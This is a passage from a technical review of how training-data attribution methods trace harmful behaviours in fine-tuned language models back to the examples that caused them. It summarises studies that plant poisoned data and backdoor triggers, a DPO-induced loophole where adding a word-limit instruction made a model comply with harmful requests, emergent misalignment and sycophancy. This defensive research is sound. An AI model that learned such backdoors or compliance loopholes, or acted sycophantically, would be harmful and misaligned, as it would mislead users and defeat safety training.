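Researchers can measure exactly how well they recognize bad training examples if they plant those examples themselves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuning three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA. In one test, 250 of the 5,000 training examples complied with harmful requests. In another, 5 percent of the examples paired the trigger "TY" with a response whose sentiment had been altered. This gave the model a backdoor, so it behaved normally unless the trigger appeared. Other tests planted factual errors, such as Na as the symbol for silver, in 100 of 1,000 examples.

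The RepT method works at one layer of the finished model and does not propagate anything through training steps. It takes the activations (the numbers that the model computes internally) at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. It joins the two into one vector and scores each training example by the cosine similarity between the example's vector and the bad response's vector.

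For Llama 2, the table shows the share of each method's 100 highest-ranked examples that were planted. LESS averages the cosine similarity of gradients over several checkpoints and adjusts for the Adam optimizer.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Silver error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| LESS | 0.425 | 0.085 | 0.177 |
| TracIn, with layer normalization | 0.281 | 0.082 | 0.243 |
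| Influence functions | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.347 |
| Chance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Gradient scores did badly partly because short responses produce larger gradients, so a dot product can favor short examples whatever they contain. LESS uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size. This helped it find the harmful answers but not the backdoor.

RepT's result shows only that it can recognize the planted examples, because Li and colleagues didn't remove its top-ranked examples and retrain. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on clean data, it complied with 0.5 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 100 percent for the poisoned model. The planted examples therefore caused the behavior as a group, but the comparison doesn't show that RepT ranked them by how much each one mattered. In the backdoor test, the trigger appeared in both the test prompts and the poisoned examples, so their activations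 might have been similar even if fine-tuning had produced no backdoor. A text search for the trigger would also have found the poisoned examples, as with the nonsense word in BehaviorTrace.

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted unsafe data in the fine-tuning sets of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Some of it was gender-biased text, and the rest was jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Their method, DABUF, uses the cosine similarity of gradients with no propagation. They criticize moderation classifiers, the usual tool, for recognizing only categories defined in advance, but DABUF itself needs a classifier to find a small set of unsafe examples for comparison. It therefore extends a classifier's findings more than it replaces them. Retraining on the filtered data made the models safer, which is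 evidence that DABUF can help reduce unsafe behavior as well as detect unsafe data, though only when that data was planted.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, compared LESS with WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful prompts and responses. In one setting, retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest improved safety more than retraining without WildGuard's top 30.

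Attribution would be most useful for data that doesn't look harmful. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that seemingly benign fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety but aren't obviously harmful. A classifier or a human reader could easily miss them.

### Ranking bad advice by its effect

Fine-tuning on narrow flawed data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether every piece of bad advice contributes equally to this effect. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. Each run used LoRA and lasted one epoch, or about 369 updates. They collected ten answers to each of 44 prompts, and another model judged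 how harmful the answers were.

They built the query from these answers, weighting each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for the same prompt, so features that good and bad answers shared, such as fluent English, tended to cancel out. They scored the training examples at the final checkpoint using both the cosine similarity of gradients, which involves no propagation, and EK-FAC, which assumes convergence.

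To test the scores, the researchers removed 20 percent of the examples and retrained the model, using 12 combinations of initialization and data order for each filter. The table gives the results for career advice.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
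| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores captured differences that WildGuard missed, although removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data gave a modest gain. Paulo and colleagues instead trained models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the highest-scoring tenth had a misalignment rate 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on the lowest-scoring tenth had a rate 20 points lower. EK-FAC did slightly better than cosine similarity. The results pointed in the same direction in ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families.

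They also trained a model on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, so accurately identifying bad advice did not guarantee finding the examples that most affected misalignment.

Even a model trained only on the low-scoring examples became misaligned, and training on a random 5 percent of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. The misalignment came mostly from the bad-advice dataset, but most examples in it were redundant, so deleting a few of the worst ones would have changed very little.

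Paulo and colleagues could not explain the ranking. A language model rated the examples for wrongness, potential harm, user vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Examples with high influence scores tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and filtering on these ratings had less effect than filtering on influence. High- and low-scoring examples may differ partly in how well they teach the narrow task. Models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth gave bad advice within the training domain in slightly under 80 percent of cases, down from about 95 percent.

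### What the query picks up

A harmful response can contain many things besides the harmful part. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a response from a fine-tuned model that recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech law. When they used this response as the query, influence functions pointed to clusters of training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

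Their alternative defines the query by a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the activation at one layer for input $x$, the score of training example $z$ is, up to sign,

$$\nabla_\theta\left[v^\top a(x)\right]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

For the revenge response, the top clusters were now about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, and came almost entirely from the harmful half of the training data. This gives an auditor a clue about what the model learned, but not an explanation, because the researchers chose the trait in advance.

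Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix removes the curvature. Further approximations remove the parameter gradients too, leaving a comparison between the training response $y$ and the response $y'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt $p$:

$$v^\top\left[a(p,y)-a(p,y')\right]$$

The crudest version, the vector filter, keeps only the term $v^\top a(p,y)$. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds plus the time to prepare the Hessian.

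They tested all four methods by filtering the training data and then retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the data was benign, and the other half contained bad medical advice, misaligned opinions, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics problems. Concept Influence worked best. The simpler methods were competitive when the harmful data resembled the behavior, as the medical advice did. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which don't look evil. Gradients were most useful when harmful data was hardest to recognize by its content.

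The vector filter did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5 percent that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small and near the bottom of the scale, and using less data tended to lower the score anyway.

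Gradient scores did much worse in another emergent misalignment test. For a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove before retraining.

| Method | Financial documents removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
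| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| All financial documents | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the harmful documents than activation similarity did, but removing the documents it selected left twice as much misalignment. EK-FAC may have missed the documents that contributed most to the misalignment. The post gives only one figure per method, so variation between training runs could also explain some of the difference.

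These results are hard to reconcile with those of Paulo and colleagues, where EK-FAC did as well as a classifier even on mixed data. The base models, kinds of advice and judges all differed. The query may also have mattered, since Paulo and colleagues contrasted good and bad answers to the same prompt. For an auditor, it matters that a language model that only read the documents removed the behavior completely when the harmful half was easy to recognize.

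### A harmful behavior that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), studies a harmful behavior that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example responses, OLMo refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of responses to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, OLMo still refused the plain request but complied 95 percent of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words".

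Xiao and Aranguri built the probe, a direction in activation space, from 150 prompts where only the DPO model complied. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the SFT model's response from those for the DPO model's response, then averaged the differences. They computed a similar difference between the accepted and rejected responses of every training pair and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe. All the activations came from the SFT model, so the ranking involved no gradients and no propagation. Adding the probe to the SFT model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the direction captured the specific behavior and not just general compliance.

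They removed the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Harmful responses to 120 real user prompts fell by 63 percent, more than when the pairs were ranked by a gradient-based method (a version of LESS) or by a language model judge that rated toxicity. Once the probe was built, ranking the pairs with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. But when they removed the smallest number of pairs, the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe. An auditor who wants a short list for human review might therefore choose a different method from a developer who can discard 8 percent of the data.

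It isn't clear how much the gradient result reflects gradient attribution itself. To save compute, Goodfire trained a separate LoRA model on a random 5 percent of the pairs for four epochs and averaged scores over its checkpoints. The scores therefore apply to that smaller run, not the DPO run that produced the behavior. They also leave out the later training steps, so the comparison can't show whether a longer horizon would have helped.

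Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top-ranked pairs reduced the behavior by 78 percent. Swapping is a stronger intervention than removal because it trains the model to refuse on those prompts, so it doesn't measure how much the original pairs contributed. The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from removing every pair that included a response from any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the responses.

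The study also partly explains the behavior. Many top-ranked pairs contained a harmful request with detailed instructions about tone or format, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. Other pairs favored refusal, and it is unclear why the model complied only when the request included a formatting instruction.

### Causes spread across a whole dataset

The same kind of probe failed on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could all answer correctly, then had the user object and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3 7B's rate rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO.

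The training pairs contained no visible cause. Only 4 percent had more than one turn, and just 11 of roughly 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked. A language model classified 5.9 percent of accepted responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance, so the data didn't reward agreement in general either.

Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy. A random 75,000 pairs from the most sycophancy-inducing half of the data were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70 percent of the dataset without making the model less sycophantic. Blank and colleagues did not test gradient scores, but even exact scores would probably have helped little, because with so much redundant data each pair's score would be close to zero.

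The explanation came from changing how the data was made. In half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every accepted response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected response. DPO in effect learns a reward of

$$r(y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability before DPO, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. When one model writes all the accepted responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the pairs is $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two writers' probabilities for the response. This rewards whatever the first writer does more often than the second, possibly including behavior that never appears in the data. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one.

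Blank and colleagues tested this account with 15 new models trained on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variance in the trained models' rates. Swapping the labels gave the clearest evidence. Training on the half written by the two Qwen models produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent with the original labels, but 0.6 percent when the accepted and rejected responses were exchanged. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the accepted responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

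This cause was a relationship between the two sets of responses, so an auditor looking for a single responsible document would have missed it. The most informative way to group the responses was by the model that wrote them, as it was when Goodfire dropped four source models. Grouping data by source may therefore work where ranking individual examples fails, provided the developer recorded who or what wrote each example.

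Other work places the origin of sycophancy earlier. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in open models after each training stage. The models were already substantially sycophantic by the end of pretraining and SFT, and preference training often had little or no further effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the responses people preferred were only slightly more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

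These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Blank and colleagues, who found that DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, another open model. Tülu 3's preference pairs came from many writers, and the benchmarks measure different things. An auditor whose query consisted of cases where the model abandoned a correct answer could blame DPO for OLMo 3's sycophancy, while one who used a broader measure could blame an earlier stage.

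### Behaviors the model already had

Filtering also fails when fine-tuning only brings out what the model had already learned. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1 percent sample of its SFT data. The starting checkpoint had finished pretraining and a further stage rich in mathematics, code and instructions. They chose seven behaviors that became more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

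For each behavior, researchers removed the top 10 or 25 percent of documents as ranked by EK-FAC, a probe, activation similarity or a language model judge. After retraining, most filters reduced the behavior no more than random removal did, with refusal as the main exception. Fewer than 0.2 percent of documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10 percent of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training documents didn't change how often the model used bold.

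Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviors. Rosser and Lee suggest that the starting model had already learned an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant responses made it adopt that persona. Beginning the starting model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to bring its behavior closer to the fine-tuned model's, which supports the persona explanation. They present that explanation as a hypothesis because a weak signal spread across all the documents could have produced similar results.

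By contrast, training on coding problems alone didn't make refusal more common, but adding the documents that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal did. The fine-tuning data seems to have taught this behavior directly, so filtering the data could remove it.

Most of these behaviors are harmless, and the experiment used a small sample of the real training data. The failure is still a warning for audits, because two of the same methods, the judge and the probe, had passed a test on planted financial advice.

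### Does the horizon matter less in short fine-tuning?

The table lists how far each study's attribution scores follow training and what the study achieved.

| Study | Horizon | Recognition | Removal | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One checkpoint | Almost perfect on planted data | Not tested for the ranking | No |
| Pan and colleagues | No propagation | Yes, on planted data | Yes, on planted data | No |
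| Paulo and colleagues | One checkpoint, or assumed convergence | Good, but worse than a classifier | Yes | Weak clues |
| Kowal and colleagues | Assumed convergence, or no gradients | Yes | Yes | Themes in the data |
| Goodfire | Several checkpoints, or no gradients | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Rosser and Lee | Assumed convergence, or no gradients | Yes, on planted data | Planted data and refusal | Hypothesis |
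| Blank and colleagues | No gradients | No visible examples to find | No | Yes, by changing the writers |

Several methods reduced harmful behavior without tracking how later training steps changed each example's effect. This may have worked because ignoring those steps matters little when the examples' scores are far enough apart. Suppose a harmful document increases a behavior by 10 units and a benign one increases it by 1, and later training preserves between half and all of each increase. The harmful document's lasting effect is then at least 5 units and the benign one's is at most 1, so the harmful document still ranks higher.

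Two harmful documents with pushes of 10 and 8 could switch ranks, though. If the first appeared early and kept half its effect, it would end up at 5, while the second could keep all 8. In a long pretraining run, later steps can erase one effect almost entirely and preserve another, so even a tenfold difference could be reversed. By this argument, horizon matters less for separating harmful documents from benign ones in a short run than for deciding which harmful document mattered most.

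The study of bad advice offers some support. EK-FAC and plain cosine similarity gave similar results, even though they make opposite assumptions about later training. The scores were also stable across seeds, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, whereas Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between pretraining runs. Much of the ranking seems to have depended on the starting model and the content of the examples, and less of it on the path that training took.

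But a small number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The bad-advice runs lasted about 369 updates, longer than the 100-step pretraining windows in which gradient dot products failed. The fine-tuned models also started out fully trained, LoRA limited how their weights could change, and the query combined hundreds of answers. Any of these differences could have made the scores more reliable.

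The tests also required less accuracy. If individual effects add up and follow a bell curve, and the scores correlate with them at 0.2, the LDS on random subsets would be about 0.2. The top-scoring fifth of 5,900 examples would still have an average effect 0.28 standard deviations above the mean. Over 1,180 examples, this adds up to about 330 standard deviations, more than ten times the typical variation between random removals of the same size. So filtering the extremes can noticeably change a model's behavior even if a single document's score is nearly worthless as evidence.

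Retraining with new data orders also hides errors about timing. Paulo and colleagues averaged over three data orders and four initializations, which tended to cancel out differences between early and late documents. Those differences remain in an audit of one finished model.

Agreement between models was also limited. In the car advice data, most pairs of models had score correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, but some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. An auditor therefore can't assume that scores from a substitute model that takes less compute will identify the same documents.

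A longer horizon wouldn't solve the main problem for diffuse causes. Each pair in the sycophancy data had a tiny, redundant effect, so tracking it over more training steps would still give a tiny number. For habits the model had already learned before fine-tuning, the calculation would have to include the earlier training stage, which unrolling only the fine-tuning steps can't do.

No study has compared these scores with exact whole-run scores on the same harmful behavior. The comparison should be feasible, since MAGIC has differentiated through LoRA fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter model. Researchers could remove the same number of documents according to each method, then retrain with the original data order and with new orders. If the whole-run scores did better only with the original order, timing would be the likely reason. If they did no better in either case, there would be a much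 stronger case for treating short fine-tuning runs with concentrated causes as an exception.

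## How can an auditor tell when an attribution is wrong?

An auditor rarely has exact whole-run scores to compare against, so has to find errors in other ways. The table lists the failures to expect, with a sign of each and a test that can expose it.

| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The cause came before the window | The behavior is already present at the window's start, or the same window produces different behavior in models with different histories | Repeat the window from a checkpoint trained without the suspected earlier data |
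| The window misses influence along flat directions | Some documents' scores keep growing as the horizon gets longer | Carry the removal to the end of training |
| Later training reverses the effect | A score changes sign between checkpoints | Measure the same removal at several later steps |
| The horizon is too long for a first-order approximation | Predicted changes are implausibly large, or the LDS falls as the window grows | Compare predicted and observed changes at each horizon |
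| The formula assumes the wrong optimizer | The scores use the SGD formula, but the model trained with AdamW | Leave an example out of one update and compare both formulas with the result |
| Gradient size passes for relevance | The same documents rank highest for unrelated queries | Rank the documents by gradient size alone |
| Loss stands in for behavior | The loss moves but the rate of harmful answers doesn't | Count harmful answers from the retrained models |
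| The cause is diffuse | Removing the top-ranked documents works no better than random removal | Remove larger shares, or group the data by source |

The usual retraining test stops where the window ends. It can detect three of these failures: a horizon that is too long, the wrong optimizer, and a ranking that mostly reflects gradient size. Scores affected by any of the other five can still have an LDS near 1.

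Clerical errors can also make an attribution wrong, and they are easier to rule out. Lee and colleagues checked the sign of their scores by comparing each subset's total score with the drop in loss after its removal. The correlation was positive for all 32 combinations of window and query, as their sign convention requires. They also regenerated the removed subsets from the random seed and added up the stored scores again. The totals matched the original records in all 384 cases per window, so the stored scores belonged to the right blocks.

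The loss must also be measured precisely enough to show the effects of removals. In the earliest of those windows, it was about 0.342 and typically varied by less than 0.0003 between removals, so rounding it to three decimal places would have hidden most of the effects.

### Does a score describe this run or the data in general?

The statement "this document made the chatbot more harmful" could be about one chatbot or about chatbots trained on this data in general. The two claims need different tests, because the effect of a document can vary a lot between training runs.

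In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this variation by retraining small image classifiers with and without individual training examples. They used either ten random initializations or ten data orders, and took the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

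With 150 training images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the initialization varied and 0.025 when only the data order varied. With 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the values were 0.69 and 0.49. So even retraining often didn't show a consistent effect from a single example.

These p-values are probably too small. The test compared 50 checkpoints trained with an example to 50 trained without it and treated all 2,500 differences as independent, although the checkpoints came from only 20 training runs.

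Fixing the starting parameters doesn't always make the effects consistent. On the digits, a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA had an average p-value of 0.79 when only the data order varied. This setup is closer to an audit of fine-tuning than the small network with a p-value of 0.025.

Some attribution scores are also much more stable than the effects they are meant to predict. On the digits with varying initializations, the cosine similarity of gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence. An auditor who gets the same ranking from a second seed therefore still has to check it by retraining.

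Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the range of models that training can produce, so it takes many runs to see the difference. A poor match between an attribution and a few retrained models may therefore reflect random variation between runs rather than a bad attribution method.

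A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs needed in each group, with and without the data:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\delta$ is the difference the auditor wants to detect. This many runs gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. In Nautiyal's experiment with a planted nonsense word, three runs with identical settings produced the word on 100, 40 and 70 percent of prompts, a standard deviation of 30 points. With that much variation, detecting a 30-point drop would take about 16 runs with the suspect data and 16 without it, and detecting a 3-point drop would take about 1,600 of each.

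An average can also hide a document's most important effect. Suppose that, of ten chatbots trained with a document, five never give dangerous advice and five give it 40 percent of the time. Without the document, all ten give it 20 percent of the time. The average is 20 percent either way, but training with the document creates an even chance of getting a chatbot that gives dangerous advice twice as often.

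Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting how removal changes the distribution of outcomes. They train the model several times, add the predicted effect of removal to each result, and compare the shifted results with the originals. This lets them rank examples by their effect on the variance or overall shape of the distribution. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make a measurement vary less between runs without changing its average much, and retraining confirmed the prediction. An ordinary LDS that averages over runs would miss this kind of influence.

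The variation between seeds doesn't affect a claim about one particular run, as long as the auditor retrains from the same training state with the same data order. But a single run can be so sensitive that removing almost any document changes its outcome. The auditor can check for this by removing several unrelated documents of similar length from the same batch, one at a time. If those removals change the behavior about as much as removing the suspect document does, the auditor shouldn't single out that document in the report.

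### Settings and methods can change the answer

Attribution methods have settings, such as the amount of damping. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* reports that most common methods are sensitive to at least some of them. Tuning these settings is difficult because measuring a method's accuracy usually requires retraining models on subsets of the data. The paper offers a way to choose the regularization in influence functions without retraining, but an auditor who uses another method may still have to retrain.

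Scores computed with exact derivatives can also be sensitive to settings. The slope of the square root in AdamW's update becomes infinite as $v$, the average of squared gradients, approaches zero. The software Lee and colleagues used avoids this by replacing $\sqrt{v}$ with $\sqrt{v+\epsilon_{\text{root}}}$. On the 86-million-parameter model, setting $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ to zero gave scores that weren't finite, while $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96. At $10^{-4}$, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

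This constant is part of the training update, so an auditor can't tune it freely. If the original run didn't use it, adding it creates a slightly different run. The auditor should first replay the window with the constant and check that the model still behaves like the original.

The choice of optimizer formula matters most when short windows are otherwise most accurate. On a digit classifier trained with AdamW, Deng and colleagues found that using the SGD formula caused a growing share of the total error as the learning rate fell and as fewer training steps remained. Shortening the window reduces the first-order error but not the error from using the wrong optimizer's formula.

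An auditor can check an attribution with a second method, but the result can be hard to interpret. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 language models fine-tuned with LoRA, scoring 1,000 random documents for each model. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. Methods that used different kinds of information generally agreed poorly. None of the comparisons involved retraining, so they don't show which methods were right.

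Even within the gradient-based group, plain gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible rank correlation. Yet the scores from one could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Both can be true because the prediction test fits a separate slope for each query, and the slope can be negative, so two exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable. This predictability offers an auditor little reassurance, because relying on a reversed ranking would mean blaming the data that made the model safer.

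Reading the top-ranked documents can reveal other problems. Schoenegger and Roth found that gradients and some other methods sometimes grouped safety refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date. The two have little in common except that neither completes an ordinary task. An auditor tracing refusals could therefore find documents that share a style of response but have nothing to do with safety.

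When methods disagree, someone could try several and report only the one that supports a preferred claim. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the query, method and settings before seeing any scores, and report every method tried.

A method that gets the exact order wrong may still separate strong influences from weak ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for TRAK. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $B$ the size of the true parameter vector. An example's influence on a query identical to itself is on the order of $B^2/n$, while its influence on an unrelated query is at most around $B/n$, so the first is larger by a factor of at least about $B$.

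TRAK's linear approximation can introduce errors as large as the influence itself, so the order within the strong group is unreliable. TRAK also compresses each gradient from $d$ numbers to $k$. This multiplies the strong influence by about $k/d$ and the weak one by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which leaves a gap of

$$B\sqrt{k/d}$$

If $B$ is 1,000 and TRAK keeps one number in a hundred, the gap shrinks from 1,000 to 100. If it keeps one in a million, the gap disappears.

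The main proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, which is rarely true of neural networks. They also compare two extremes, an identical query and an unrelated one, while bad advice in training may only loosely resemble the harmful response. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should trust a list of likely causes more than the order of the examples on it.

### Blaming a group of documents

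Audit reports often attribute a harmful behavior to a group of documents, such as all the forum posts that discourage people from taking medicine. Adding up their individual scores ignores how the documents interact.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for these interactions. If $u_i$ is the predicted change in the parameters after removing document $i$, removing a group $S$ changes the query by about

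$$\sum_{i\in S}\nabla q^\top u_i+\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^\top H_q\,u_j$$

Here $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second term is large when the documents push the parameters in similar directions and the query has high curvature along those directions.

Suppose 100 documents are near copies of each other. Removing any one of them moves a parameter by 0.01, along a direction where the query's slope is 1 and its curvature is 2. Each document's first-order score is 0.01, and its second-order term is 0.0001. The 100 scores add up to 1, but the second-order term for removing all the documents together is also 1, so the predicted effect is 2, twice the sum of the scores.

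If the same 100 documents had pushed in unrelated directions, the second-order term would be only 0.01. Random subsets of a large dataset are usually more like this case, so scores can do well on a standard LDS test and still be wrong about the effect of a group of near copies.

If the query is the loss on a harmful response and that loss has positive curvature, summing the scores of a group of documents underestimates the group's effect when the documents encourage the response and overestimates it when they discourage it. In the second case, removing the documents lowers the loss, but the second-order term partly cancels the drop.

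Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of datasets and small models. They chose groups of similar examples, then retrained the models without each group. The interaction term improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Summed scores from TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

The same problem affects lists of top-ranked examples. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction examples. The model scored 19 percent on grade-school math problems when the team chose the examples that ranked highest individually, 47 percent when they chose at random, and 53 percent when they accounted for interactions between examples. The highest-ranked examples tended to be redundant. An auditor who reads only the top 100 documents may see many versions of the same document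 and miss other causes.

The formula still assumes that the parameters change in proportion to the amount of data removed, so retraining without the group gives better evidence.

The data may be responsible for a behavior even when a removal test fails, because whole documents may be too coarse a unit to test. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Coalson and colleagues that used influence functions to trace toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the highest-ranked 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

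The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens, subtracted the gradients of nontoxic queries, and penalized about 2 percent of the tokens during pretraining. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues caution that a change to the training data can succeed even if the explanation that motivated it is wrong.

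### Which records does an audit need?

The claims an auditor can test depend on what the developer saved.

| Records | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Complete training state at the start of the window, data order and code | Replay the original window, calculate exact scores and test them by retraining |
| Parameters from several checkpoints and the training data | Train new branches, or use dot products or SOURCE |
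| Final model and training data | Measure how sensitive the finished model is to each example |
| Final model alone | Measure the behavior, and test documents obtained elsewhere |

An auditor needs the complete training state to replay a window from the middle of a run. This state includes the parameters, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. Lee and colleagues restored all of these after their 91,553-step run hit a time limit at step 88,788, then completed the remaining steps from exactly where the run had stopped.

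The optimizer state is easy to overlook because a model can run without it. AdamW commonly keeps 99.9 percent of its average of squared gradients at each step, so about 90 percent of the old average remains after 100 steps. An auditor who resets the optimizer state to zero can therefore change the size of the updates throughout a 100-step window. If AdamW kept 95 percent at each step instead, less than 1 percent of the old average would remain after 100 steps, and the mistake would mainly affect the early steps.

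These records take little storage. For the 152-million-parameter model, the parameters and both running averages take about 1.8 gigabytes per checkpoint. The order of all 5.9 million blocks fits in about 23 megabytes. The developer should also record the batch boundaries, the learning rate schedule and any changes to the data mixture. Deng and colleagues note that replaying a recorded training log is a straightforward way to match these parts of the procedure.

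Preparing the data can take longer than a short retraining. When Lee and colleagues resumed their run, rebuilding the dataset and starting up took 2.35 hours, while the remaining training took 0.7 hours. With a similar startup time, launching 48 short retrainings separately would waste more than 110 hours. The auditor should prepare the data once and reuse it.

If the developer kept only the final model and the training data, the auditor can't reconstruct what happened during training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring how sensitive the final model is to each training example. Their reference test is to train the model further, then adjust and average the results. They show that existing gradient-based methods all approximate this test in different ways.

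Wei and colleagues tested first-order methods and influence functions on tables, images and text. First-order methods sometimes approximated the effects of further training well, but their accuracy fell as the amount of further training increased. Influence functions were more stable but, surprisingly, less accurate.

A finished model can be insensitive to a document that influenced it during training. For example, the chatbot may have learned a piece of bad advice from a document so thoroughly that it has nothing more to learn from it, which leaves the document's gradient close to zero. The auditor could report this insensitivity, but couldn't conclude from it that the document played no part in the behavior.

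### A worked audit

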